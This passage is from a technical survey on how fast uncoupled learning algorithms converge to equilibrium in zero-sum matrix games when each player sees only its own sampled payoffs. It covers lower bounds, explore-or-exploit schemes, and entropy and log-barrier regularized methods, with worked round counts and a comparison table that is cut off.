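where $\varepsilon$ is a number between $-\tfrac1{12}$ and $\tfrac1{12}$. The minimizing player chooses the row and the maximizing player the column. Every observed loss is 0 or 1, and the matrix gives the probability of a 1. Suppose the players know the size of $\varepsilon$ but not whether it is positive or negative.

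The maximizing player doesn't need to know $\varepsilon$, because its only equilibrium policy is to play each column half the time, which gives both rows an expected loss of $\tfrac12$ for every $\varepsilon$. The minimizing player's equilibrium policy does depend on $\varepsilon$. It plays the first row with probability $1/(2-6\varepsilon)$, which is about 0.515 for $\varepsilon=0.01$ and 0.485 for $\varepsilon=-0.01$. Any policy it chooses has a gap of at least $|\varepsilon|/2$ in one of the two games. This is the positive game if it plays the first row at most half the time, and the negative game if it plays the first row at least half the time.

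Now let the maximizing player's policy be $(\tfrac12+s_t,\ \tfrac12-s_t)$, so that $s_t$ is its deviation from equilibrium. The expected losses of the two rows are

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac{s_t}{3}-2s_t\varepsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad\tfrac12-\tfrac{s_t}{3}.$$

The minimizing player's payoff distribution doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$ when it plays the second row, and depends on $\varepsilon$ only through the product $s_t\varepsilon$ when it plays the first. When $s_t=0$, its payoffs are tosses of the same fair coin in both games, so it can't tell the games apart however long it plays. Telling apart two coins whose biases differ by $\Delta$ takes on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ tosses, so with small deviations of size $s$, telling the games apart takes on the order of $1/(s\varepsilon)^2$ rounds.

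| Deviation $s$ | Chance of a loss in row 1, $\varepsilon=0.01$ | Chance of a loss in row 1, $\varepsilon=-0.01$ | Rounds to tell the games apart, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6567 | 0.6767 | 40,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.5313 | 0.5353 | 1 million |
| 0.01 | 0.5031 | 0.5035 | 100 million |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Never |

### Why the exponent is one quarter

Each round in which the minimizing player uses its first row adds information of order $(s_t\varepsilon)^2$. After $T$ rounds, the total is therefore at most of order

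$$\varepsilon^2\sum_{t=1}^{T}s_t^2,$$

and the player can reliably tell the games apart only once this total reaches a constant.

Last-iterate convergence limits the total. A deviation of $s_t$ gives the maximizing player a gap of about $|s_t|/3$, so if the gap must shrink like $t^{-a}$, the deviations must too. The sum is then of order $T^{1-2a}$ (for $a$ below $\tfrac12$), and the sign of $\varepsilon$ stays hidden as long as $|\varepsilon|$ is below order $T^{-(1/2-a)}$. Since the minimizing player's gap can be as large as $|\varepsilon|/2$, the two players' gaps are of order

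$$T^{-a}\quad\text{(maximizing player)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad T^{-(1/2-a)}\quad\text{(minimizing player)}.$$

A maximizing player who converges faster makes its opponent converge more slowly. With $a=0.4$, the opponent's gap shrinks only as $T^{-0.1}$. The larger of the two gaps shrinks fastest when $a=\tfrac12-a$, which gives $a=\tfrac14$.

Fiegel and colleagues turn this into a proof by adding a third game, with $\varepsilon=0$:

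1. Suppose the players run their algorithms in the third game. After $T$ rounds, the minimizing player's probability of playing the first row is either at most $\tfrac12$ or at least $\tfrac12$, and one of these outcomes has a probability of at least one half. That outcome is a mistake in one of the other two games.
2. If $|\varepsilon|$ is a small enough multiple of $T^{-1/4}$, the observations in that other game are so similar that the outcome still has a probability of at least one quarter.
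3. With at least that probability, the gap is $|\varepsilon|/2$ or more, so the root-mean-square gap is at least $|\varepsilon|/4$.

No method can guarantee a root-mean-square gap of at most $t^{-1/4}/236$ in all these games, even if the guarantee only has to hold from some late round onward.

Under the theorem's assumptions, the players may know the possible matrices and share random numbers, and the minimizing player may even know $s_t$ exactly. The only restriction is that neither player sees the maximizing player's sampled actions. Fiegel and colleagues consider it reasonable to hide these actions even from the maximizing player because that player already knows its equilibrium policy and has nothing to learn.

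But ordinary bandit algorithms do learn from their own draws, which in these games contain information the opponent needs. If the minimizing player mixes its rows evenly, the second column's payoff is $\varepsilon$ higher than the first's, so the maximizing player can learn the sign of $\varepsilon$ from its own results. It could then reveal the sign to the opponent by leaning toward one column. A lean of 0.01 makes the two rows' losses differ by about 0.007, which the opponent can detect within roughly 10,000 rounds. Without such a signal, the opponent would need about 100 million rounds to learn the sign of $\varepsilon=\pm0.01$ from a lean of that size.

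So the proof doesn't rule out a faster method that signals in this way, but Maiti et al. and Hait et al. cite the theorem as a limit on bandit feedback in general.

### Rare large deviations and the choice of average

Instead of deviating slightly in every round, the maximizing player could help the opponent learn by playing its equilibrium policy in most rounds and occasionally committing to a single column, so that $s_t=\pm\tfrac12$. One such round helps the opponent learn as much as 2,500 rounds with a deviation of 0.01. Whether this strategy is worthwhile depends on how heavily the guarantee penalizes a rare large gap.

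To cover different penalties at once, Fiegel and colleagues measure the gap by its $p$-th moment,

$$\|\mathrm{EG}_t\|_p=\big(\mathbb E[\mathrm{EG}(\mu_t,\nu_t)^p]\big)^{1/p}.$$

For $p=1$ this is the expected gap and for $p=2$ the root-mean-square gap. Suppose the maximizing player makes a large deviation with probability $q_t$ and otherwise plays its equilibrium policy. Its contribution to the $p$-th moment is of order $q_t^{1/p}$, so a guarantee of $t^{-a}$ allows $q_t=t^{-ap}$. By round $T$ there have been about $T^{1-ap}$ informative rounds, which leaves the minimizing player with a gap of order $T^{-(1-ap)/2}$. The two rates are equal when

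$$a=\frac{1-ap}{2},\qquad\text{or}\qquad a=\frac{1}{2+p}.$$

The limit is therefore $t^{-1/3}$ for the expected gap and $t^{-1/4}$ for the root-mean-square gap, which is why papers quote different rates for the same theorem. Maiti and colleagues give $T^{-1/3}$, for example, and Fiegel and colleagues (2026) give $t^{-1/4}$.

The formula stops applying above $p=2$. Suppose the player deviates by $h$ with probability $(r/h)^p$, which keeps the $p$-th moment at about $r$ for any $h$ between $r$ and $\tfrac12$. The average of $s_t^2$ is then $r^ph^{2-p}$. For $p$ below 2, the largest deviations are the most informative for a given penalty. At $p=2$ the size makes no difference. Above 2 the best choice is a steady deviation of size $r$, the case already worked out, so the exponent stays at one quarter.

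The theorem is about moments, so high-probability bounds need a separate argument. If a bound must hold in all rounds at once with probability 99%, then in 99% of runs the maximizing player never makes a large deviation. Only steady small deviations can then help its opponent, so the exponent is again one quarter. The log-barrier method of Fiegel and colleagues (2026) reaches this rate.

A bound that must hold with probability 99% in each round separately is much weaker. The players could explore together in a random 1% of rounds and play their best estimates in the rest. After $t$ rounds they would have about $t/100$ rounds of useful experience, so in any given round the gap would be of order $(t/100)^{-1/2}$ with probability 99%. Ignoring constants, that is 0.01 after a million rounds. However, if $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure, this bound grows like $\delta^{-1/2}$ as $\delta$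 shrinks, whereas high-probability bounds usually grow only like a power of $\log(1/\delta)$.

### Exploring together or exploiting together

Fiegel and colleagues (2025) construct a method that reaches the limits for $p$ up to 2, to within logarithmic factors. In each round, either both players explore or both exploit. When they explore, each plays one round of its own copy of a standard low-regret algorithm, here EXP3-IX, and updates it. When they exploit, each plays the average of the policies its copy has produced so far.

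The probability of exploring in round $t$ is

$$q_t=t^{-p/(2+p)},$$

which is $t^{-1/3}$ for the expected gap and $t^{-1/2}$ for the root-mean-square gap. In the second case, the players explore in about $2\sqrt t$ of the first $t$ rounds. The average policy improves like one over the square root of the number of exploring rounds, so its gap is of order $t^{-1/4}$. The chance that the current round is itself an exploring round adds at most $\sqrt{q_t}=t^{-1/4}$ to the root-mean-square gap. If the players explored more often, this second term would dominate, and if they explored less often, the first would. After a million rounds, they have explored about 2,000 times and explore with probability 0.001.

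The players have to choose the same rounds. To do this without communicating, they share a single number $u$, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 before play starts, and explore whenever the running total

$$u+q_1+q_2+\dots+q_t$$

passes a whole number. With $q_t=t^{-1/2}$ and $u=0.5$, the first exploring rounds are 1, 2, 4, 6 and 9. Each round is an exploring round with probability exactly $q_t$, and the total number of exploring rounds is never much below its expected value.

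Without the shared number, one player would usually explore while the other exploited. The proof that average policies converge would then no longer apply, because it adds up the two players' regrets over the same rounds. There is also a practical problem, since in the lower-bound games a minimizing player who explores against an opponent at $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ learns nothing about $\varepsilon$.

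Fiegel and colleagues don't recommend using the method in practice. They object that it relies on a shared number, that it still computes average policies in almost every round, and that the players learn nothing from the exploiting rounds, which serve only to satisfy the guarantee.

Drawing one stored policy per game, as described earlier, would avoid computing the average but require storing the policies. The more serious problem is that most rounds are wasted. In a run of 100 million rounds tuned for the root-mean-square gap, the players learn from only about 20,000. If they had explored throughout, their average policy would have a gap of order 0.0001 instead of about 0.007, ignoring constants.

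A2L, the method of Cai, Luo and colleagues, avoids the shared number and the wasted rounds but converges more slowly. Regularized methods, described in the next section, reach $t^{-1/4}$ without a shared number or averages.

### What the exponents mean in rounds

A small change in the exponent can change training time enormously. If we ignore constants and logarithms, a gap that shrinks as $t^{-a}$ reaches 0.01 after $100^{1/a}$ rounds.

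| Exponent | What converges at this rate | Rounds for a gap of 0.01 | Factor in rounds to halve the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Average policy | $10^4$ | 4 |
| 1/3 | Current policy, expected gap (the limit) | $10^6$ | 8 |
| 1/4 | Current policy, root-mean-square gap (the limit) | $10^8$ | 16 |
| 1/5 | Current policy under A2L, with high probability | $10^{10}$ | 32 |
| 1/8 | Current policy, best high-probability rate in 2023 | $10^{16}$ | 256 |

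At a thousand rounds a second, $10^4$ rounds take ten seconds, $10^8$ take a little over a day and $10^{16}$ take more than 300,000 years.

The theorems establish how training time grows as the target gap shrinks, but the constants in their bounds leave the time needed for any particular gap very uncertain. For two actions per player, the proven upper bound on the root-mean-square gap of the explore-or-exploit method is about $48\,t^{-1/4}\log(8t^2)$, which takes about $7\times10^{22}$ rounds to fall to 0.01. The lower bound of $t^{-1/4}/236$ is below 0.01 from the first round, so it doesn't prove that a gap of 0.01 takes long to reach.

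### Where the limit does not apply

The limit applies only to players who must play well throughout learning. It does not apply to output convergence, because the maximizing player can then deviate freely during training, which lets its opponent learn $\varepsilon$ to within order $T^{-1/2}$. For the same reason, it does not apply when players play the average in the last round of a fixed horizon.

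The argument also depends on the player not seeing its opponent's actions. A player who sees which column its opponent chose can estimate each entry of the matrix separately, and $\varepsilon$ changes both entries of the first row by the same amount regardless of $s_t$. In *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions*, Zhang (2026) uses this information to reach a rate of order $\sqrt{d/t}$ at every round.

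Some games are also easier than the worst case. Ito, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Learning Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback*, study games whose only equilibrium is pure, meaning that each player always uses one particular action. Both players run Tsallis-INF, a bandit algorithm that picks the policy minimizing

$$\sum_{s<t}\langle\hat\ell_s,\mu\rangle-4\sqrt t\sum_a\sqrt{\mu(a)},$$

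where $\hat\ell_s$ is the importance-weighted estimate from round $s$. The second term keeps every action's probability above zero.

The rate depends on how clearly the equilibrium actions beat the others. Let $\Delta(a)$ be the minimizing player's extra loss from using action $a$ instead of its equilibrium action, when its opponent plays the equilibrium action. Let $\omega$ be the sum of $1/\Delta(a)$ over all its other actions, and define $\omega'$ in the same way for the maximizing player. Ito and colleagues prove that the expected gap of the current policies is at most of order

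$$\frac{(\omega+\omega')\log t}{\sqrt t}.$$

The proof uses a negative term in the regret bound for Tsallis-INF, proportional to $\sqrt t$ times the distance between the current policy and the equilibrium. In these games, each player's regret against its equilibrium action plus the size of this term is at most of order $(\omega+\omega')\log t$. The two players' regrets sum to at least zero, because neither player can profit by leaving the equilibrium while its opponent stays there. The distance terms are therefore also at most of order $(\omega+\omega')\log t$, and dividing by $\sqrt t$ gives a convergence rate of order $(\omega+\omega')\log t/\sqrt t$.

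Pure equilibria allow this because the payoff differences $\Delta(a)$ between a player's actions remain as the opponent converges to its equilibrium action. A player who tries another action therefore still learns how much worse it is.

Letting the constant depend on the game would not by itself allow a faster rate. In the proof of the lower bound, the games with $\pm\varepsilon$ approach the game with $\varepsilon=0$ as $T$ grows, so a faster rate is possible near that game only if its constant grows without bound among almost identical games. For general games with mixed equilibria, Ito and colleagues prove game-dependent bounds on regret, and hence on the average policy, but not on the current policy.

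The constants can also make the faster rate useless, because they can be arbitrarily large, as Hait and colleagues point out. With two actions per player and $\Delta=0.1$ for both, $\omega+\omega'$ is 20, and the bound reaches 0.01 after about 4 million rounds if we ignore logarithms and other constants. With $\Delta=0.001$, reaching 0.01 takes 40 billion rounds, 400 times as many as a $t^{-1/4}$ rate would need. A developer usually can't tell in advance which case applies, because computing $\omega$ requires knowing the equilibrium and the payoffs around it.

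A pure equilibrium also makes it easy to choose what to deploy. Ito and colleagues prove that once $T$ exceeds a constant times $(\omega+\omega')/\Delta_{\min}$, where $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest of either player's differences, the players' most frequent actions form the exact equilibrium with probability at least three quarters. With $\Delta=0.1$ in the two-action example, this threshold is a constant times 200 rounds. Repeating the whole run and taking the most common answer makes the probability of error fall exponentially with the number of runs.

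## Algorithms for players who see only their own payoffs

The methods in this section all run mirror descent on a regularized game, like the methods for payoff vectors. Bandit feedback makes this harder because importance-weighted estimates are extremely noisy for rare actions. As before, the regularized equilibrium also moves whenever the regularization strength $\tau$ shrinks. The first method with a proven rate appeared in 2023, and the first to reach the best possible high-probability exponent, one quarter, appeared in 2026.

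### Entropy regularization with capped estimates

Cai, Luo, Wei and Zheng gave that first rate in *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*. Both players start from the uniform policy. In round $t$ the minimizing player draws $a_t$, observes $\ell_t$ and computes, for every action $a$,

$$g_t(a)=\frac{\ell_t\,\mathbb 1[a=a_t]}{\mu_t(a)+\beta_t}+\tau_t\log\mu_t(a).$$

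The first term estimates the loss, and the second comes from entropy regularization. The player then takes a mirror descent step,

$$\mu_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\mu\in\Omega_{t+1}}\big\{\eta_t\langle g_t,\mu\rangle+D(\mu,\mu_t)\big\},$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $\Omega_t$ contains only the policies that give every action a probability of at least $1/(dt^2)$. The schedules are

$$\eta_t=t^{-5/8},\qquad\beta_t=t^{-3/8},\qquad\tau_t=t^{-1/8}.$$

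The constant $\beta_t$ caps the loss estimate at $1/\beta_t$, which is about 178 after a million rounds. It also biases the estimate downward. For an action with probability $\beta_t$, the average estimate is half the true loss. The minimum probability keeps $\log\mu_t(a)$ from growing too large in magnitude. With 10 actions, this minimum is $10^{-13}$ after a million rounds, which is far too small to make the player explore.

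With probability at least $1-O(\delta)$, the gap at every round is at most of order

$$\sqrt d\,\log^{3/2}(dt/\delta)\;t^{-1/8}.$$

The proof follows the divergence between the current policies and the regularized equilibrium. Each round, the penalty removes a fraction $\eta_t\tau_t$ of it, while three errors push it back up. A rough calculation gives the level at which each error balances the penalty:

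- The bias from the cap keeps the divergence at about $\beta_t/\tau_t$.
- Unlucky runs of capped estimates keep it at about $\eta_t/\beta_t$.
- The regularized equilibrium moves by about $1/t$ per round, which keeps it at about $1/(t\eta_t\tau_t)$.

Under the schedules above, all three are $t^{-1/4}$. The distance between policies scales as the square root of the divergence, so it is of order $t^{-1/8}$, as is the bias from regularization.

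If the bound only has to hold in expectation, the cap is unnecessary, and removing it also removes its two errors. Sampling noise then keeps the divergence at about $\eta_t/\tau_t$. Balancing this against the movement of the equilibrium gives $\tau_t=t^{-1/6}$, $\eta_t=t^{-1/2}$ and a gap of order $t^{-1/6}$, the same rate that Cai, Luo, Wei and Zheng prove for the expected gap.

This rate is still slower than the $t^{-1/5}$ that the similar calculation gave for noisy payoff vectors, because the moving equilibrium adds more error here. With squared distance, a small shift of the equilibrium adds less error as the policies approach it. But the proof's bound on the Kullback–Leibler divergence allows an increase proportional to the shift, up to a logarithmic factor, no matter how close the policies already are.

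The high-probability bound is too weak to use directly. Even if its unstated constant were 1, with 10 actions per player and $\delta=0.01$ the bound would stay above 1 until about $10^{26}$ rounds. The method also guarantees that its average regret per round shrinks like $t^{-1/8}$ against any opponent, including one that follows a different algorithm.

Dong, Wang and Yu extended the result in 2024 to smooth monotone games, which include zero-sum matrix games but also allow more players and continuous strategies. Fiegel and colleagues (2025) credit them with a high-probability rate of $T^{-1/8}$ for the gap. Maiti and colleagues instead cite their rate as $T^{-1/6}$ in expectation for bilinear games. They point out that this guarantee is weak because it applies to the average of the policies across many independent runs, so the policies in any single run could be far from equilibrium. Around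 the same time, Chen and colleagues studied smoothed best-response methods, in which each player estimates its actions' losses and moves its policy toward the actions that look best, while keeping some randomness.

### Regularizing before each draw

Fiegel and colleagues (2025) removed both the cap and the minimum probability. Their algorithm, Uncoupled Regularized EXP3, keeps $\tau$ fixed and splits each update in two. (EXP3 is EXP3-IX without the cap.) With a uniform reference policy, the steps are

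$$\mu_t(a)\propto\tilde\mu_t(a)^{1-\eta_t\tau},\qquad\tilde\mu_{t+1}(a)\propto\mu_t(a)\,e^{-\eta_t\hat\ell_t(a)}.$$

The first step slightly flattens the stored policy $\tilde\mu_t$. The player draws its action from the flattened policy $\mu_t$, and the second step applies the ordinary, uncapped loss estimate.

Suppose $\tilde\mu_t=(0.9,0.1)$, $\eta_t=0.2$ and $\tau=0.5$. The first step gives $\mu_t=(0.878,0.122)$. If the player draws its first action and loses 1, the estimate is 1.14 and the action's probability falls from 0.878 to 0.852. If it draws its second action and loses 1, the estimate is 8.2 and the action's probability falls from 0.122 to 0.026. One loss on a rare action can therefore change the policy a lot, so it is surprising that the method works without a cap.

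It works because the Kullback–Leibler divergence gives rare actions little weight. Write $z_t$ for the pair of policies the players use, $\tilde z_t$ for the stored pair and $z_\tau^\star$ for the regularized equilibrium. Since the penalty and the loss estimate both refer to $z_t$, strong monotonicity applies directly and gives

$$\mathbb E_t\big[D(z_\tau^\star,\tilde z_{t+1})\big]\le(1-\eta_t\tau)\,D(z_\tau^\star,\tilde z_t)+\mathbb E_t\big[D(z_t,\tilde z_{t+1})\big].$$

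The last term is the noise. For the minimizing player it is at most

$$\frac{\eta_t^2}{2}\sum_a\mu_t(a)\,\mathbb E_t[\hat\ell_t(a)^2]\le\frac{\eta_t^2}{2}\sum_a\mu_t(a)\cdot\frac1{\mu_t(a)}=\frac{\eta_t^2d}{2}.$$

The estimate's mean square can be as large as one over the action's probability, but the divergence multiplies it by that probability. The two factors cancel, so the two players' combined noise is at most $\eta_t^2d$ on average.

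Now set $\eta_t=2/(\tau(t+1))$ and let $D_t$ be the expected divergence. The recursion becomes

$$D_{t+1}\le\Big(1-\frac{2}{t+1}\Big)D_t+\frac{4d}{\tau^2(t+1)^2},$$

and induction on $t$ gives

$$D_t\le\frac{4d}{\tau^2t}.$$

The earlier bound by Dong, Wang and Yu is of order $1/(\tau\sqrt t)$, but it holds with high probability and covers more games. If we ignore constants and the number of actions, the older bound is 0.01 and the newer one is 0.0001 when $\tau=0.01$ and $t$ is 100 million rounds.

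When the divergence from the regularized equilibrium is small, the gap in the original game has two parts. The distance to the regularized equilibrium adds a term of order $1/(\tau\sqrt T)$, and the bias of that equilibrium adds a term of order $\tau$. These terms are equal when $\tau^2=T^{-1/2}$, so the best $\tau$ and the resulting gap are both of order $T^{-1/4}$.

### What the theorem guarantees in numbers

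Unlike most results in this area, the theorem has explicit constants. With $d$ actions per player and

$$\tau=\Big(\frac{2d}{T}\Big)^{1/4}\frac1{\sqrt{\log d}},$$

the root-mean-square gap in round $T$ is at most

$$3\sqrt2\,\Big(\frac{2d}{T}\Big)^{1/4}\sqrt{2\log d}.$$

With 10 actions per player and $10^8$ rounds, $\tau$ is about 0.014 and the bound is about 0.19, whereas the exponent alone would give 0.01. Lowering the bound to 0.01 takes about $1.4\times10^{13}$ rounds, or more than 400 years at a thousand rounds a second.

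With two actions per player, Uncoupled Regularized EXP3 needs about $2.5\times10^{11}$ rounds for a bound of 0.01, still far fewer than the roughly $7\times10^{22}$ that the explore-or-exploit method needs. Going from 10 to 1,000 actions multiplies the required rounds by 900, which is less than one might expect.

However, a root-mean-square bound does little to rule out bad runs. If the root-mean-square gap is 0.19, the gap could exceed 0.5 in up to 15% of runs.

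### Removing the fixed horizon

Because $\tau$ depends on $T$, the guarantee holds only near round $T$, as is usual with a fixed horizon. Fiegel and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this limitation by letting $\tau_t$ fall like $t^{-1/4}$, but could not prove convergence. The regularized equilibrium approaches an equilibrium of the original game as $\tau_t$ falls, but it can do so too slowly when an equilibrium policy gives some action probability zero.

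They used a modified doubling trick instead. Stage $i$ lasts $T_i=32\,i\,2^i$ rounds and starts a new copy of the algorithm with a smaller $\tau$. A new copy plays badly at first, so the players keep using the previous copy most of the time. In round $j$ of the stage, they use the new copy with probability

$$\min\Big\{1,\ \frac1{T_i}\,e^{j/S_i}\Big\},\qquad S_i=8\cdot2^i.$$

The exponential arises because the new copy's gap limits how often the players can use it. Using the copy with probability $p$ adds $p$ times its squared gap to the mean square, so $p$ can rise only as fast as the squared gap falls. The squared gap is roughly proportional to one over the number of rounds the copy has played, so the players can use the copy with probability proportional to that number. The number of rounds then grows at a rate proportional to its current value, which is exponential growth.

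Stage 10, for example, lasts 327,680 rounds. For about the first 66,000, the players use the new copy less than 1% of the time. After about 104,000 rounds, they use it every time, having used it in only about 8,000 rounds until then.

This scheme gives a root-mean-square bound at every round,

$$30\,\Big(\frac{2d}{t}\Big)^{1/4}\sqrt{2\log d\,\log t}.$$

The exponent is optimal, but the larger constant and the extra logarithm loosen the bound. When each player has 10 actions, the bound at $10^8$ rounds is 5.8, about 30 times the fixed-horizon bound, and it stays above 1 until about $2.4\times10^{11}$ rounds. The players must also switch between copies in the same rounds, so they need a shared random number, as in the explore-or-exploit method.

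### The log-barrier method

In April 2026, Fiegel and colleagues (2026) removed the shared number, the fixed horizon and the restriction to root-mean-square bounds. They replaced entropy with the log-barrier

$$\Psi(\mu)=-\sum_a\log\mu(a),$$

both as the penalty and as the source of the divergence in mirror descent. The derivative of $\Psi$ with respect to $\mu(a)$ is $-1/\mu(a)$, so the regularized loss estimate is

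$$\hat g_t(a)=\frac{\ell_t\,\mathbb 1[a=a_t]-\tau_t}{\mu_t(a)}.$$

The mirror descent step then has a simple form in terms of the reciprocals of the probabilities:

$$\frac1{\mu_{t+1}(a)}=\frac{1-\eta_t\tau_t+\eta_t\ell_t\,\mathbb 1[a=a_t]}{\mu_t(a)}+\lambda_t.$$

The number $\lambda_t$ is the same for every action and makes the probabilities sum to one. The schedules are

$$\eta_t=\eta\,(t+T_0)^{-3/4},\qquad\tau_t=\tau\,\log\!\Big(\frac{t+T_0}{\delta}\Big)(t+T_0)^{-1/4},$$

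where the offset $T_0$ makes the first steps small enough for the proof. If both players run the algorithm with suitable constants, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the gap is at most $4d\,\tau_t$ at every round. This is the optimal rate of $t^{-1/4}$, up to logarithms.

The log-barrier also changes where the players settle. At the regularized equilibrium,

$$\mu_\tau(a)=\frac{\tau}{L(a,\nu_\tau)-c},$$

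where the constant $c$ makes the probabilities sum to one. An action that costs $\Delta$ more than the best one therefore keeps a probability of roughly $\tau/\Delta$. Under entropy regularization its probability relative to the best action is $e^{-\Delta/\tau}$. For $\Delta=0.5$ and $\tau=0.01$, the log-barrier gives about 0.02 and entropy about $2\times10^{-22}$. The log-barrier player keeps testing its bad actions, so it can notice if one of them becomes good. In exchange, every bad action adds up to about $\tau$ to the gap, so the bias grows with $d$ instead of $\log d$.

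### Why the noise stays bounded

In the reciprocal form of the update, the observed loss multiplies the chosen action's term by a factor that depends only on $\eta_t$, $\tau_t$ and $\ell_t$ and is close to 1 however rare the action is. Suppose a player with $\eta_t=0.01$ draws an action that has probability 0.001 and incurs a loss of 1. Ignoring the penalty, $1/\mu(a)$ rises from 1,000 to 1,010, and the probability falls to 0.00099. Multiplicative weights would multiply the probability by $e^{-10}$, leaving about $5\times10^{-8}$. The player would then try the action again only after about 20 million rounds on average, unless the penalty restored its probability first.

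The same contrast appears in the terms that control the noise in the two proofs. For the minimizing player they are

$$\text{entropy: }\sum_a\mu_t(a)\,\hat\ell_t(a)^2=\frac{\ell_t^2}{\mu_t(a_t)},\qquad\text{log-barrier: }\sum_a\mu_t(a)^2\,\hat\ell_t(a)^2=\ell_t^2.$$

The entropy term is at most $d$ on average, which was enough for a root-mean-square bound, but it can be very large in a round with a rare action. The log-barrier term is at most 1 in every round.

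This makes a high-probability bound possible. Fiegel and colleagues (2026) take the exponential of a measure of the error multiplied by roughly $\sqrt t$. Because the noise is bounded, they can show that the expected value of this exponential, after a small correction, never rises from one round to the next. The probability that it ever exceeds $1/\delta$ times its starting value is therefore at most $\delta$, so the bound covers all rounds at once.

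### Tracking the gradient instead of the equilibrium

Even with a bounded noise term, the regularized equilibrium still moves as $\tau_t$ changes. Fiegel and colleagues (2026) therefore measure the size of the regularized gradient $G_\tau(z_t)$ at the current policies instead of the distance to that equilibrium. Ignoring the constraints on probabilities, this gradient is zero exactly at the regularized equilibrium, so a small gradient, like a small distance, means that the players have nearly converged. But the gradient's size changes very little when $\tau_t$ changes.

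The low-stakes version of the $xy$ example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the payoff is $0.01\,xy$ and the penalty is the squared distance from the reference point $(0.5,0)$. The regularized equilibrium is $(0.4,0.2)$ at $\tau=0.02$ and $(0.25,0.25)$ at $\tau=0.01$. Halving $\tau$ moves the equilibrium by 0.16, about a third of the old equilibrium's distance from the origin. For players at the old equilibrium, the size of the gradient rises from zero to only 0.0022. The equilibrium moves this far because the low stakes make it sensitive to the penalty. The low stakes also mean that the move hardly affects the gap, which is 0.006 at the old point and 0.005 at the new one.

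Fiegel and colleagues (2026) explain the argument first for squared distance, bounded noise and no constraints. Let $U_t$ be the expected squared size of $G_{\tau_t}(z_t)$. Three things happen to it each round:

- The step against the gradient removes a fraction of about $2\eta_t\tau_t$, which is of order $1/t$.
- Noise adds order $\eta_t^2$, or $t^{-3/2}$.
- The change in $\tau_t$, which is of order $t^{-5/4}$, adds about $t^{-5/4}\sqrt{U_t}$.

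Suppose that $U_t$ is of order $t^{-1/2}$. The third contribution is then also of order $t^{-3/2}$, and the recursion

$$U_{t+1}\le\Big(1-\frac1t\Big)U_t+O(t^{-3/2})$$

keeps $U_t$ at order $t^{-1/2}$. The gradient's size is therefore of order $t^{-1/4}$. Removing the penalty changes it by at most order $\tau_t$, which is also $t^{-1/4}$.

The full proof is much longer. With the log-barrier, the gradient's size is measured using a weight for each action that depends on its current probability, so the measure changes from round to round. The proof must also handle the constraint that probabilities sum to one. Fiegel and colleagues ask whether a simpler proof exists, and whether other regularizers could also work with a decreasing $\tau_t$, perhaps without the high-probability guarantee.

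### The missing constants

Fiegel and colleagues (2026) do not compute the constants in their bound, but they expect them to be large in theory and conjecture that they would be reasonable in practice. Zhang later worked through the proof with explicit parameters and found a bound of order $d^2t^{-1/4}$, up to logarithms. Under this bound, reaching a gap of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $d^8/\varepsilon^4$ rounds, compared with $d/\varepsilon^4$ for Uncoupled Regularized EXP3. Going from 10 to 100 actions multiplies the first round count by 100 million and the second by 10.

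With Zhang's parameters, the bound first falls below 1 after about $3\times10^{53}$ rounds when each player has 10 actions, $\delta=0.01$ and a free constant takes the smallest value for which Zhang checks the conditions. Zhang wanted to find the dependence on $d$ and did not try to make the constants small, so a more careful analysis might do much better. For now, the theorem shows that the optimal exponent is achievable but gives no useful estimate of how long a developer should train.

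The large power of $d$ also affects the comparison with A2L, whose high-probability bound is of order $d^{1/5}t^{-1/5}$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the log-barrier bound is smaller only after $d^{36}$ rounds, when both are about $d^{-7}$. That is a gap of 0.008 with two actions and $10^{-7}$ with 10. Unless the game is tiny, A2L's older bound is therefore better at any accuracy a developer is likely to want, despite its worse exponent in $t$. The algorithms themselves could compare quite differently, since A2L holds its policies fixed for very long phases while the log-barrier method learns from every round.

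### A faster-looking result for convex sets

The $t^{-1/4}$ rate of Maiti and colleagues also holds with high probability at every round, but it requires the exact expected payoffs described earlier, which they call fundamentally different from sampled ones. Their result covers games in which each player chooses a point from a convex set and the payoff is linear in each player's choice. The point could represent a list of prices or a way to divide a budget. Matrix games with mixed strategies are a special case.

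Because a player in such a set cannot try each action in turn, it compares its running average with policies shifted slightly toward a few test points. It chooses these points so that together they reveal the payoff in every direction, then estimates the whole payoff vector by linear regression. A regularizer fitted to the shape of the set replaces the entropy used for probabilities. Each step is efficient if the player can quickly find the best point in its set for any linear payoff.

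If each set has dimension $d$, the bound is of order $d^3t^{-1/4}$, up to logarithms. For $d=10$, it guarantees a gap of 0.01 only after about $10^{20}$ rounds, even if the constant is 1.

A developer with sampled payoffs could approximate this feedback by freezing both policies and averaging many games. But in phase $t$ the algorithm compares policies that differ by only about $1/t^2$, so each average would need about $t^4$ games to be accurate enough. The phase has about $t^3$ rounds, so it would need about $t^7$ games in total. The gap after $k$ games would then be of order $k^{-1/8}$, an exponent no better than the one from 2023. The lower bound for sampled actions doesn't carry over to exact payoffs, since its proof relies on sampling noise. Maiti and colleagues leave open the best possible rate for their setting.

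### Choosing among the methods

Uncoupled Regularized EXP3 has the strongest explicit bound of the methods that avoid averaging, for a developer who knows the length of training and needs only the final policy to be good. If the policy must be good throughout training, the doubling version is suitable, provided that the players can share a random number. Sharing one is easy when the same program trains both players, but not when they belong to different organizations.

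If rare bad runs are unacceptable, only the methods with high-probability guarantees are suitable. A2L has the better proven bound at realistic accuracies, but the log-barrier method is the natural choice when averaging policies is impractical. The constants in the log-barrier method's theorem are unknown, so a developer would have to test the resulting policies instead of relying on the theorem.

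The table compares the methods for sampled payoffs. The last column ignores constants and logarithms, and $\varepsilon$ is the target gap.

| Method | Type of bound | Holds at every round | Extra requirements | Rounds for gap $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy with capped estimates (2023) | High probability | Yes | None | $d^4/\varepsilon^8$ |
| Explore or exploit | Root-mean-square | Yes | Shared random number, averaging | $d^2/\varepsilon^4$ |
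| Uncoupled Regularized EXP3 | Root-mean-square | No, only near $T$ | Known horizon | $d/\varepsilon^4$ |
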